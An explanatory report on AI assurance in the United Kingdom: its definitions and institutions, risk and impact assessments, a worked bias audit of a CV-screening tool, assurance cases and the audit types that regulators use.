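# AI assurance, algorithmic auditing and algorithmic transparency standards in the United Kingdom

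## What AI assurance means and who does it in the UK

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. It includes tests of a system's accuracy, audits that compare how it treats different groups of people, reviews of how an organisation manages the risks of its AI, and the reports and certificates used to communicate the findings. Developers do some of this work on their own products, their customers do some, and a growing industry of consultancies, software firms and testing bodies sells the rest.

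The United Kingdom has no general statute on AI, so it relies heavily on assurance. The government published principles, asked existing regulators to apply them, and encouraged a private market to supply the evidence, whereas the European Union passed an AI Act in 2024. The UK government also requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS).

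### The definition and its parts

The official definition of AI assurance comes from *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy until July 2026. The definition has three parts. Measuring means gathering data, numerical or otherwise, on how a system functions and what effects it could have. Evaluating means assessing risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in technical standards or regulators' guidelines. Communicating means getting the result to people who can use it, through a report, dashboard, public statement or, eventually, a certificate.

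Most of the difficulty is in evaluating. DSIT gives the example of a company that has built an AI system to sift job candidates and brings in an outside auditor. The auditor measures the system's results and finds that it is more likely to pass candidates who live in a certain area. Home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so the pattern might be unfair, but the auditor can only call it unfair if someone has already decided which differences matter and how large they may be. DSIT writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

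Now take an employer that buys such a tool instead of building one. A vendor has trained software to score CVs. The employer runs several thousand applications through it, and its recruiters read only the CVs with the highest scores. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) lists the parts needed to assure this tool. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which published the roadmap and was then the government's expert body on the responsible use of data and AI, took the list from accountancy.

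| Part | What it means | For the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | One answers for the system, one examines it, one relies on the result | Vendor, auditor, employer |
| Subject matter | An identifiable thing that assessors can measure consistently | One version of the scoring model, used for one kind of job |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | A stated limit on how far pass rates for men and women may differ |
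| Evidence | Enough of it, and relevant and reliable | Scores for a large set of real applicants whose sex the auditor knows |
| Conclusion | A finding that conveys how much assurance the work has given | This version met the limit, or missed it, on these applicants |

The list is demanding. A vendor that calls its tool "responsible" gives an assessor nothing to measure. Even if the vendor reports 95% accuracy, the employer still needs to know what counted as a correct score and whose CVs went into the test.

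The CDEI also distinguished trust from trustworthiness. People risk harm if they trust a system that does not deserve it, and they lose the benefits of a good system if they distrust it. Assurance is meant to align trust with trustworthiness, which the CDEI called justified trust. This requires finding out whether a system is trustworthy (an information problem) and giving people the evidence at a level they can follow (a communication problem). In focus groups for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), members of the public did not always want to understand assurance in depth. They looked for familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. A certification mark can reassure people even if nobody tested the system carefully, so it is possible to solve the communication problem without solving the information problem.

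### Who needs proof, and who can give it

The people involved with the CV tool want different things from an assessor. The vendor needs clear standards and rules to know what to build and when it might be liable. It also holds nearly all the evidence, including the model, the training data and the test results, and has the most to gain if that evidence is interpreted favourably.

The employer wants to know whether applicants with high scores would do the job well. The vendor's tests may not show this, because the vendor ran them on other applicants for other jobs. The employer also has its own duties under data protection and equality law. Its recruiters, whom the CDEI would class as frontline users, need to know what a score means and what results to expect from the tool.

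A regulator such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would ask the narrower question of whether the employer and vendor had met particular legal duties. It would want records it could inspect and would have little use for a general claim of accuracy.

According to the CDEI, people affected by AI decisions, such as a job applicant whose CV no person read, need to understand enough about the use of AI in those decisions to exercise their rights. The CDEI's table of what each group contributes to showing that a system is trustworthy lists "N/A" for affected individuals, who depend entirely on what others choose or are required to disclose.

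One piece of evidence rarely meets the needs of all these people. Suppose an audit found that men and women passed the CV screen at the same rate. The employer could worry less about one legal risk, and the ICO would have one relevant fact among many. The rejected applicant would learn almost nothing about why the tool scored her CV as it did.

Assurance is first-, second- or third-party depending on how the checker is related to what is being checked. In first-party assurance an organisation examines its own system or conduct, as when the vendor tests its scoring model. In second-party assurance a customer or partner does the checking. The employer, for example, might ask the vendor for documents or try the tool on last year's applications before paying for it. In third-party assurance an independent body does the checking. The employer is a second party when it reviews the vendor's model,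 but a first party when it reviews its own hiring procedure, which includes the tool.

The CDEI argued that first- and second-party checks will in many cases fall short, because the companies involved have business interests in the result and outsiders cannot tell whether a report faithfully reflects the system. This seems right, but the qualification "in many cases" is important. The CDEI also pointed out that banks treat in-house checks on their models as a crucial function, and a vendor's engineers will usually know more about its system than an outside auditor. Third parties can have conflicts of interest too. In DSIT's recruitment example, the auditor agrees the scope of the audit with the company's staff and afterwards helps the developers fix the problems it found. If the same auditor returned a year later, it would be assessing fixes it had helped to make.

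### What accountancy and safety engineering can lend

The word "assurance" came to AI from accountancy. Investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on the opinion of an independent firm that examines them. Cyber security and quality management borrowed the model long before AI did. The CDEI also drew on industries such as aviation and medicine, where assurance concerns whether equipment operates safely.

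Assessors in some of these fields test performance directly, while those in others review an organisation's processes or confirm that accountable people considered the right issues at the right time. AI assurance has inherited both approaches, which can give conflicting results. For example, a vendor with excellent procedures for managing bias may still sell a biased CV tool.

The comparison with accountancy helps show what a proper check would look like, but it is less useful as a guide to what AI assessors can do now. Financial auditors work to accounting rules that their profession has debated and written down over generations. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that technical standards for AI are still developing and that it is unclear which standards AI systems and their assessors should meet. The government also warned that certifying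 assurance methods too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist.

DSIT's own guide illustrates the gap. It lists international standards relevant to a bias audit, sorted by the question each would help to answer, and it names the same two documents for how to measure bias and for whether, and how much, bias is acceptable. But a method for measuring a difference between groups does not establish how large a difference an employer may tolerate. Some of these questions will probably never be settled. The CDEI accepted that nobody can formally guarantee the fairness of an AI system's outputs, and that whether a particular decision was fair is a matter of individual judgement in context.

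A second problem is that a CV tool and the way it is used can change after an audit. When an auditor signs off a company's accounts, the year is over and the figures won't change. But the vendor of a CV tool may retrain it on new data, the employer may begin using it for a different kind of job, or applicants may start writing their CVs with chatbots, producing text unlike anything in the original test. Aircraft designs change too, but the manufacturer needs approval for the changes. An audit of the CV tool holds for one version and one population of applicants, and it can go out of date without anyone noticing.

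DSIT proposes repeating checks throughout a system's life and combining several techniques. In its example of product certification, the certifier also requires the company to run a consistent management system, which gives some reason to expect that later products will conform too. This is sensible, but it means the customer relies partly on the organisation's habits, which are less direct evidence about the tool than a test of it.

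### Why the UK came to rely on assurance

The CDEI published its roadmap in December 2021, before the government had settled on an approach to AI regulation. The roadmap described a market that had the necessary elements but little coordination, and it named six areas for work: demand for assurance, supply, standards, professional skills, regulation and independent research. The CDEI wrote that companies were buying assurance mainly to protect their reputations, and it warned of "ethics washing", in which a company commissions checks only on whatever will make it look good.

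The government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* followed in March 2023 and gave assurance a definite job. It set out five principles for AI in every sector:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** systems should work securely and safely, and organisations should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to get suitable information about a system and its outputs.
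- **Fairness:** systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** there should be effective oversight and clear lines of responsibility.
- **Contestability and redress:** where appropriate, people should be able to contest a harmful decision or outcome.

Existing regulators interpret these principles for their own sectors, on the theory that the risk of an AI system depends on where people use it. No new regulator enforces them. DSIT described the principles as the "what" and assurance and technical standards as the "how". For the CV tool, the fairness principle sets a goal, equality and data protection law impose binding duties, and some form of assurance has to show whether the tool and its users comply.

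The advantage of this arrangement is flexibility. A hospital scanner and a CV tool can fail in very different ways, and a medical regulator knows more about scanners than a general AI regulator would. The drawback is that no general law obliges companies to buy assurance. Demand has to come from sector regulators, customers or fear of embarrassment, and according to DSIT's market report of November 2024, it still came mostly from fear of embarrassment. The report drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. About 98% were familiar with risk assessments, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The figure for bias audits is not encouraging, since employers buying CV tools particularly need them and people can be familiar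 with the term without knowing much about the technique.

DSIT published the *Introduction to AI assurance*, a guide for organisations new to the subject, in February 2024, between the white paper and the market report. By then the government had absorbed the CDEI into DSIT and renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The government's assurance documents had a commercial purpose throughout. The 2021 roadmap, the 2024 guide and the market report all cited the UK's cyber security industry, worth nearly £4 billion, as an example of what AI assurance might become, and the 2025 roadmap addressed the quality of the firms already selling it. A government can legitimately want both reliable checks and a profitable industry, but these aims can conflict, since a market can grow very well on assurance that mostly protects its customers' reputations.

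Legislation has remained a possibility. In 2024 the government said it intended to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), later wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The UK bodies and their departments

Six public or national bodies come up repeatedly in this field.

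- **The ICO** regulates data protection, publishes guidance on how the law applies to AI, and assesses whether organisations using AI comply.
- **The British Standards Institution (BSI)** is the national standards body, which represents the UK in international standards work and also offers a service that tests algorithms and datasets.
- **The National Physical Laboratory (NPL)** is the national centre for measurement science, and runs the AI Standards Hub with BSI and the Alan Turing Institute.
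- **The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS)** is the sole national accreditation body, and checks that organisations which test, inspect or certify are competent and impartial.
- **The Government Digital Service (GDS)** works on modernising government and public services, and has run the ATRS.
- **The AI Security Institute (AISI)**, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests the most advanced AI models for the government.

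None of the six would routinely examine the CV tool. AISI focuses on the most advanced general models, and the ATRS does not apply to private employers. UKAS would assess a firm that certified the tool, but not the tool itself. BSI would test it only if someone asked and paid. The ICO could investigate, and it is the only one of the six with legal powers over the employer, but it has no duty to approve the software before the employer uses it.

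In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, which made it harder to say which ministers are responsible for this work. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) raised the question of where GDS would end up. A day later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) placed it in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The business department took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

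The Cabinet Office's list mentions neither the ATRS nor assurance policy. The ATRS has most likely moved to DCMS with GDS, although the Cabinet Office has some claim to it as the new lead on AI in the civil service. It is less clear which department is responsible for assurance policy, but the Cabinet Office is likelier because it holds AI strategy as a whole. The AI minister works across the Cabinet Office and DBIST, and a letter from the science committee's chair, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), is addressed to him at both. Support for a young industry looks like business policy, which would suit DBIST. Most of the recent signs point to the Cabinet Office, however, including that it issued the minister's statement to Parliament of 12 October. In that statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that reducing AI risks may increasingly depend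 on independent verification of important claims about how systems are developed and operated. This is close to a definition of assurance, though he was referring to the most powerful systems and probably not to CV tools.

AISI's role in the wider assurance market is unclear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, proposed that it should help British assurance firms become trusted providers, share its testing software with them and help set requirements for government contracts. They conceded that this is outside its present remit as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. The government has moved slightly in that direction with an extra £120 million for AISI, partly to develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

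## The techniques of assurance and what each can prove

British guidance on AI assurance describes several techniques, which suit different questions and different stages in a system's life. According to DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies that opened in 2023, a team can start an impact assessment while it is still deciding what to build, but a bias audit has to wait until development, when there are results to compare. Risk and impact assessments rely mostly on structured judgement, performance tests and bias audits on measurement, and formal verification on mathematical proof. A CV-screening tool might meet its accuracy target in a performance test but do badly in a bias audit because it rejects qualified women far more often than qualified men.

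### Risk and impact assessments

A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. DSIT gives the example of an online education company that is thinking of using AI to choose videos for its users. Staff describe their worries in workshops and answer detailed questionnaires, and the company's internal auditors then score the risks and write a report. An employer could do the same before buying a CV tool. Its recruiters, lawyers and IT staff would list possible failures, such as a leak of applicants' data or a low pass rate for disabled people, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and make someone responsible for reducing that risk.

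A risk assessment relies mostly on what the people doing it know. If none of them has taken a career break, they may not think to ask how the software scores one, and any risk they don't list won't be scored. DSIT also counts reputational damage to the organisation as a risk, so a company could produce a thorough assessment that mostly covers risks to itself.

In an impact assessment, the team considers a system's effects on people, including their equality, privacy and other rights, and sometimes on the environment. UK data protection law requires one form, the data protection impact assessment, when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk.

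A more ambitious form comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022). The institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, designed it for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a database of scans that the NHS planned to open to researchers and companies. Applicants would have to complete the assessment to get the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's user guide (2022) sets out seven steps:

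1. The applicant's team meets for two or three hours to fill in a template. The team describes the project and the people it affects, then imagines the best and worst cases, both when the system works as intended and when it fails. It rates each possible harm for importance, urgency, difficulty and detectability, and proposes a remedy.
2. The platform's Data Access Committee screens the applications.
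3. The NHS AI Lab holds a workshop where patients and members of the public discuss the project. A rapporteur appointed by the NHS writes a separate account for the committee.
4. The team revises its template in light of the workshop.
5. The committee decides whether the team gets the scans.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment, with a contact for questions.
7. The team revisits the assessment after two years, or sooner if the product changes significantly.

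This process is more than form-filling because the NHS committee could withhold something the applicant needs. The committee could also compare the applicant's account with the rapporteur's. In DSIT's example, a waste company answers a questionnaire about its new sorting system and publishes the results, but nothing in the example would stop the company from going ahead if its answers were bad.

The process still has gaps. The committee controls only NHS scans, so a team it refused could train its system on other data. Only successful applicants have to publish, so the public might never learn why the committee rejected a project. An impact assessment is also a set of predictions. Patients at the workshop might worry that a system will misread scans from older machines, but someone would have to test it on such scans to find out.

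The institute described these assessments as largely untested in the public sector, with most of the evidence for them coming from other fields. The NHS AI Lab, which was to run the workshops, lasted only from 2019 to 2024, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. The design is therefore better evidence of what a good impact assessment would contain than of whether it prevents harm. No committee has to approve the CV tool before the vendor can sell it. The nearest equivalent is the employer, which could refuse to buy the tool until the vendor had completed an assessment and listened to some job applicants.

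### Compliance audits, performance tests and proofs

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) divides algorithmic audits into technical audits of a system's inputs or outputs, compliance audits of whether a team has followed required processes, inspections by regulators, and sociotechnical audits of a system's effects on society. Most audits that companies buy are technical or compliance audits.

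In a compliance audit, the auditor lists the requirements that apply under law, regulation or the organisation's own policies, then asks for evidence on each, such as contracts, logs and training records. The auditor also checks a sample of cases to see whether staff do what the documents describe, and reports any gaps. The ICO's audits of recruitment software against data protection law are partly of this kind, as are checks against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A compliance audit can miss a tool that doesn't work. An employer might have every document in order and still use software that ranks applicants no better than chance, if none of the listed requirements covers accuracy.

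Performance testing fills that gap. The vendor decides what counts as a correct answer and sets a target, then runs the tool on CVs kept out of the training data and counts the errors. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 94% of the business leaders knew of the technique.

The hard part of testing a hiring tool is knowing the correct answer. If "correct" means that a recruiter invited the applicant to interview, a tool that copies the recruiters' prejudices will score well. If it means that the applicant went on to do the job well, the vendor has data only on people who got the job and cannot know how the others would have done.

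Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Someone first writes the requirement as a precise statement about every possible input. For the CV tool it might be that two CVs identical except for the applicant's name always get the same score:

f(CV, name A) = f(CV, name B), for every CV and every pair of names.

A mathematician or software then tries to prove the statement from a description of the system, or finds a pair of CVs that disproves it. A proof covers every possible pair, not just the thousands a tester could check. Proofs become much harder as models grow, but the vendor could make this one easy by deleting names before the model reads the CVs.

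Formal verification can prove only that a model meets the requirements someone thought to write down, and "treat women fairly" is very hard to write as an equation. In DSIT's example, consultants verify a bank's model for assessing mortgage applications. DSIT overstates the result when it concludes that the process ensures any potential errors come to light before the bank uses the model. The proof would still be valid if the model marked down an applicant who mentioned a women's football team.

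### A bias audit in numbers

For a bias audit of the CV tool, the auditor chooses one version of the software, one kind of job and the groups to compare, then obtains each applicant's group and result and calculates how the results differ between groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for jobs as retail managers. Experienced recruiters read all the CVs without seeing the tool's scores, and judge 400 of the men and 400 of the women to be qualified.

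| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Selected by the tool | 300 (30%) | 200 (25%) |
| Qualified applicants selected | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 60 of 600 (10%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Share of those selected who were qualified | 80% | 90% |

The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, which is 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The tool passes, and would still have passed if it had selected eight fewer women.

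The ratio takes no account of luck. To allow for that, the auditor can divide the gap between the two rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. Overall the tool selected 500 of 1,800 applicants, or 27.8%, so the calculation is:

z = (0.30 − 0.25) / √[0.278 × 0.722 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)] = 0.05 / 0.0212 ≈ 2.35

If the tool had no underlying tendency to select one sex more than the other, a gap at least this large would appear in only about 2% of such batches. Statisticians usually call anything below 5% significant, so the tool passes the ratio test and fails the significance test. With a tenth as many applicants, the ratio would still be 0.83, but z would be 0.74, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how large it is relative to what chance would typically produce. A small employer will rarely have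 enough applicants to tell whether a gap is due to chance, and a very large one may find significant gaps that are too small to matter.

So far the auditor has not considered who was qualified. The tool selected 60% of the qualified men and 45% of the qualified women, rejecting 160 qualified men and 220 qualified women. The disparity looks far more serious from this 15-point gap than from the impact ratio.

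The measures disagree because a larger share of the women were qualified, 50% against 40%. A group's selection rate depends on how many of its members are qualified as well as on how the tool treats them:

selection rate = (share qualified × rate at which the tool selects the qualified) + (share unqualified × rate at which it selects the unqualified)

If the tool had treated women as it treated men, selecting 60% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified, it would have selected 280 women, or 35%. The impact ratio misses much of the harm because it compares the women's actual 25% with the men's 30%, when the women's stronger applications would have put them ahead under equal treatment. The last row of the table shows that the selected women were more often qualified than the selected men. This partly reflects the stricter standard the women had to meet, but an employer could mistake it for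 good news for women.

No adjustment would make every measure equal, so someone has to decide which one matters. "Demographic parity" means equal selection rates, and "equal opportunity" means equal selection rates among the qualified. If a tool selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people, its overall selection rates will be equal only if both groups have the same share of qualified people or the tool cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones. For a shortlist, equal opportunity seems closer to what most people mean by fairness, but it needs a trustworthy judgement of who was qualified, and the recruiters who make that judgement may be biased. The impact ratio needs only a count, which probably explains much of its popularity.

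A performance test might have missed all of this. The tool classified 1,340 of the 1,800 applicants correctly, but that 74% accuracy rate does not show how the errors were distributed among applicants.

A bias audit can miss unfair treatment too. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the American nonprofit World Privacy Forum, describes "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system looks fair to each group separately but treats a combination of groups badly. The CV tool could have acceptable figures for women and for Black applicants while rejecting most Black women. An audit also covers only people who applied, so it misses anyone who gave up on the application form. DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* warns that hiring technology can exclude people who lack access to it or the skills to use it because of age, disability, income or religion.

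### Why UK law sets no ratio

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that American regulators issued in 1978, and even there it is only a starting point. Kaye and Dixon point out that under the guidelines a smaller gap can count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. In 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" and warned employers against relying on it alone. New York City's bias-audit law requires employers to publish impact ratios but does not set a pass mark.

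The Equality Act 2010 sets no numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. A practice that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Statistics help to show disadvantage but do little to establish proportionality, which depends on what the job requires and whether the employer could have chosen a fairer method. A school that teaches in Welsh might be able to justify a language requirement even if it produces a very low ratio between the selection rates of ethnic groups. An employer whose CV tool selects women at 0.83 times the rate of men might still lose its case if another tool would find equally good staff with less harm to women.

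In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service test that minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The Court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but did not have to explain why. An employer using AI in recruitment may similarly not know why its software selects some applicants over others, and that ignorance would not protect the employer.

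The law also limits how the employer can close a gap. Adding points to every woman's score would improve the impact ratio but could discriminate directly against men. A developer who downloads a fairness tool may not realise this. Kaye and Dixon found that AI Fairness 360, free software that IBM originally developed, includes a method for removing "disparate impact" based on research that uses the 80% benchmark, an American rule of thumb. A UK employer that relied on this method to change its hiring could meet the benchmark and still break the law.

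### What four funded teams found

Auditors often lack the data for a calculation like the one above, because many employers don't know their applicants' ethnicity or disability. Auditors also have little guidance on which measure to use. In 2023 DSIT and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge to find solutions. The Open University (2024) reported that 75 teams applied and four won funding. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the total funding at over £465,000 and describes the results.

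The software company Coefficient Systems, working with Bays Consulting, tested large language models for bias in CV screening. The team generated eight CVs for each of four jobs, identical except for the names, and had nine models rank them 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model favoured women and Black candidates for a human resources post, and men and Asian candidates for a senior software engineering post.

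This is unusually good evidence of cause, because the CVs were otherwise nearly the same and names are the obvious explanation for any consistent preference. The test also shows how averaging can hide bias. If a tool favours women for one job and men for another, its overall impact ratio may look excellent. But the team tested general-purpose models, and the commercial products that employers buy, many of which the team found were closed to outside scrutiny, may behave differently. A test that varies only the name would also miss bias against anything else in a CV, such as a gap for childcare. The team released its testing software, Fairground, as open source.

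Researchers at King's College London examined Foresight, a model being trialled to predict cardiac arrest in hospital patients. On more than 10,000 patient records, it did worse for people with short medical histories, who included younger patients and emergency admissions. It also relied too heavily on diagnostic codes and too little on laboratory results and vital signs. Women were underrepresented in its training data because of disparities in how hospitals had identified cardiac arrest. The team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines to it. Its performance became stable across long and short records, and clinicians at a workshop agreed with it about 90% of the time. That agreement is encouraging, but clinicians had underdiagnosed women in the first place, so evidence that the model caught more real cardiac arrests among women would be more convincing.

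The Open University already had a system that predicts which students may need help. Its team chose two measures, equal opportunity and the difference in selection rates, and found gender and disability bias that varied between course modules. In focus groups, tutors generally trusted the system's alerts, and the team concluded that training and professional judgement guarded against following them blindly. The team also piloted a dashboard that showed students their own predictions, and students wanted clear recommendations along with the data.

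The Alan Turing Institute's team tested FinBERT, a model that classifies financial text as positive or negative. The team compared texts about the Global North and the Global South, using both invented statements and real news, and found no significant disparity. But it found that FinBERT performed inconsistently on real news, and that adding a strongly positive statement or a large number could change the model's classification. The team also built FAID, a tool for recording fairness information throughout development.

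DSIT concluded that all four projects had detected some bias, but this overstates the Turing result. A model that anyone can fool with a large number has a serious reliability problem, which may or may not be unfair to a particular group. The projects better support a narrower conclusion, that a useful bias audit requires a good deal of knowledge about the setting. For example, seeing why a short hospital record might put a patient at risk required people who understood those records.

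### The claim that 38% of tools are harmful

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government argued for better quality control by citing Kaye and Dixon's review as a sign that up to 38% of these tools might rely on harmful metrics. The review does not fully support that claim.

Kaye and Dixon gathered more than 30 guides, questionnaires, frameworks and software packages, mostly from governments and international bodies, and judged that 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18 (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised. One was the four-fifths rule, including software based on it. The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, such as how far a degree raised an applicant's score. Critics have shown that both can give misleading explanations.

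A mention does not show harm. The US Government Accountability Office was listed because it had named AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider. Singapore's financial regulator was listed partly for a document that discussed SHAP and LIME while warning that such techniques might introduce bias. The sample was also not random, and it was so small that one tool more or less would change the result by almost six percentage points. None of the seven tools was British or came from the UK's commercial assurance firms, whose quality the government was discussing.

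The underlying worry is still reasonable, because people do take a measure from one setting and apply it in another without checking that it fits. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 companies selling algorithmic hiring assessments, three of which explicitly mentioned the four-fifths rule. But the 38% figure isn't an estimate of how often measures are misapplied in this way, or of how much damage this does.

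### Assurance cases

An employer that used all these techniques would have many documents but no obvious way to tell whether together they supported a conclusion. An assurance case organises them. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail have long written safety cases, and the same structure works for fairness or any other property.

The author begins with a claim, and should state exactly what is true of which system in which setting. The author then breaks the claim into smaller ones and argues that they would be enough to establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a test result or an audit. Finally, the author or a critic looks for rebuttals, which are facts that would undermine the evidence or the argument. The author has to answer any rebuttals or weaken the claim.

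Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York adapted this structure to machine learning in 2021 with a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Developers work through six stages and build part of the case at each:

1. They define the model's role and the safety requirements of the system around it.
2. They turn those requirements into measurable ones for the model.
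3. They collect data and show that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
5. They verify it on data that played no part in its development.
6. They test it inside the full system and plan how to detect conditions it was not built for.

After a failure at one stage, the developers return to an earlier one. The order is useful because people must say what the model has to achieve before they see how well it does. Otherwise a vendor could run twenty fairness measures and report only the one with the best result.

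York's method is for assuring the safety of systems such as self-driving vehicles. The Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform extends the approach to goals such as fairness and explainability. Users of this free, open-source software draw the case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and can publish it for others to examine. According to DSIT's guide, the Turing has worked with York on such tools, with a particular interest in health research.

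For the CV tool, the main claim might be that version 3 does not put qualified women at a disadvantage when this employer uses it to shortlist retail managers. A short case would look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The tool selects qualified women and qualified men at about the same rate | A bias audit of 1,800 applicants | The recruiters who judged the CVs may share the tool's biases |
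| Future applicants will resemble those in the audit | A comparison of applications over two years | The employer is about to recruit in new regions |
| Recruiters use the scores as intended | Logs, and observation of recruiters at work | Recruiters may behave differently when nobody is watching |
| The employer will notice if results get worse | Monthly figures, and a manager with authority to switch the tool off | The vendor may update the model between checks |

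The argument is that a tool which treated qualified people equally in the audit will keep doing so if the applicants, recruiters and software stay much the same, and that the employer will find out if they don't. A critic might object to the argument itself, for instance because the online form discourages some women from applying.

The people who write assurance cases usually want to reach a favourable conclusion, which is a well-known weakness of the technique. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The remedy is to have someone with no stake in the result write the rebuttals.

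The employer's case fails at the first row because, in the bias audit, the tool selected 60% of qualified men and 45% of qualified women. The employer would have to get the tool fixed or stop using it. A vendor in the same position might be tempted to change the main claim instead, and say that the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. The same audit would fully support that claim, even though 220 qualified women had lost their chance of a job.

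## Algorithmic audit as regulators practise it

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system against stated criteria that produces a finding. The criteria can come from company policy, industry standards or regulations, as in the definition by Deborah Raji and colleagues given in the University of Edinburgh's *L2 privacy auditing*.

Many people use the word "audit" more loosely. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) warned in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that audits are so poorly defined that outsiders struggle to verify a company's claim that its product has been audited. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found that in laws and policies, "audit" may mean either a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

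It helps to separate an audit from three activities that people often confuse with it.

| Activity | What it involves | How it ends | For the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Measuring one property of a system | A result, such as an error rate | The vendor counts how many qualified women the tool selects |
| Inspection | Looking directly at documents, premises or a working system | A record of what the inspector saw | ICO staff watch the tool score applications |
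| Audit | Comparing evidence, including tests and inspections, with stated criteria | A finding on each criterion, usually with recommendations | An auditor reports whether the vendor meets data protection law |
| Investigation | Establishing whether a particular organisation broke the law | A decision, which may bring a fine or an order | The ICO follows up a complaint that recruiters filtered applicants by ethnicity |

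The boundaries are not strict. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts a regulator's inspection as one kind of audit, and an investigator may audit an algorithm to gather evidence. But the differences affect how reassuring a good result should be. If the ICO investigated the vendor over one complaint and took no action, the vendor could not fairly claim to have passed an audit, because the investigators had no reason to check anything beyond that complaint.

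### Three ways to examine an algorithm

*Auditing algorithms* (2022), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), sets out how four British regulators approach audits. The DRCF was formed in 2020 and consists of the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The paper uses "audit" to mean any assessment of an algorithmic system, which is broader than the definition above and includes impact assessments. It divides audits into three types according to what the auditor examines.

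In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether the organisation has suitable policies for the algorithm and followed them, and whether the people overseeing the system really scrutinise its recommendations. An empirical audit measures the algorithm's effects from its inputs and outputs. In a technical audit, the auditor examines the data, source code and method, and may interview the developers about what they trained the model to optimise.

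Suppose an empirical audit of the CV tool found that it rejected too many qualified women. The auditor would know there was a problem but probably not its cause. A technical audit might trace it to training data drawn from past hires, most of them men. A governance audit might then establish that the vendor's engineers had noticed the pattern before release and that nobody had the authority to delay the launch. The DRCF suggested that regulators could use an empirical audit before a technical one, which makes sense because technical audits take a lot of time and need much more access.

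Empirical audits are also the only type that outsiders can usually carry out without permission. The Advertising Standards Authority created digital avatars to find out whether children were seeing online gambling adverts, and the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to see what TikTok would recommend to them. But researchers told the DRCF that they feared legal action for collecting data from websites or creating fake users, and Facebook disabled the accounts of a New York University team studying political disinformation.

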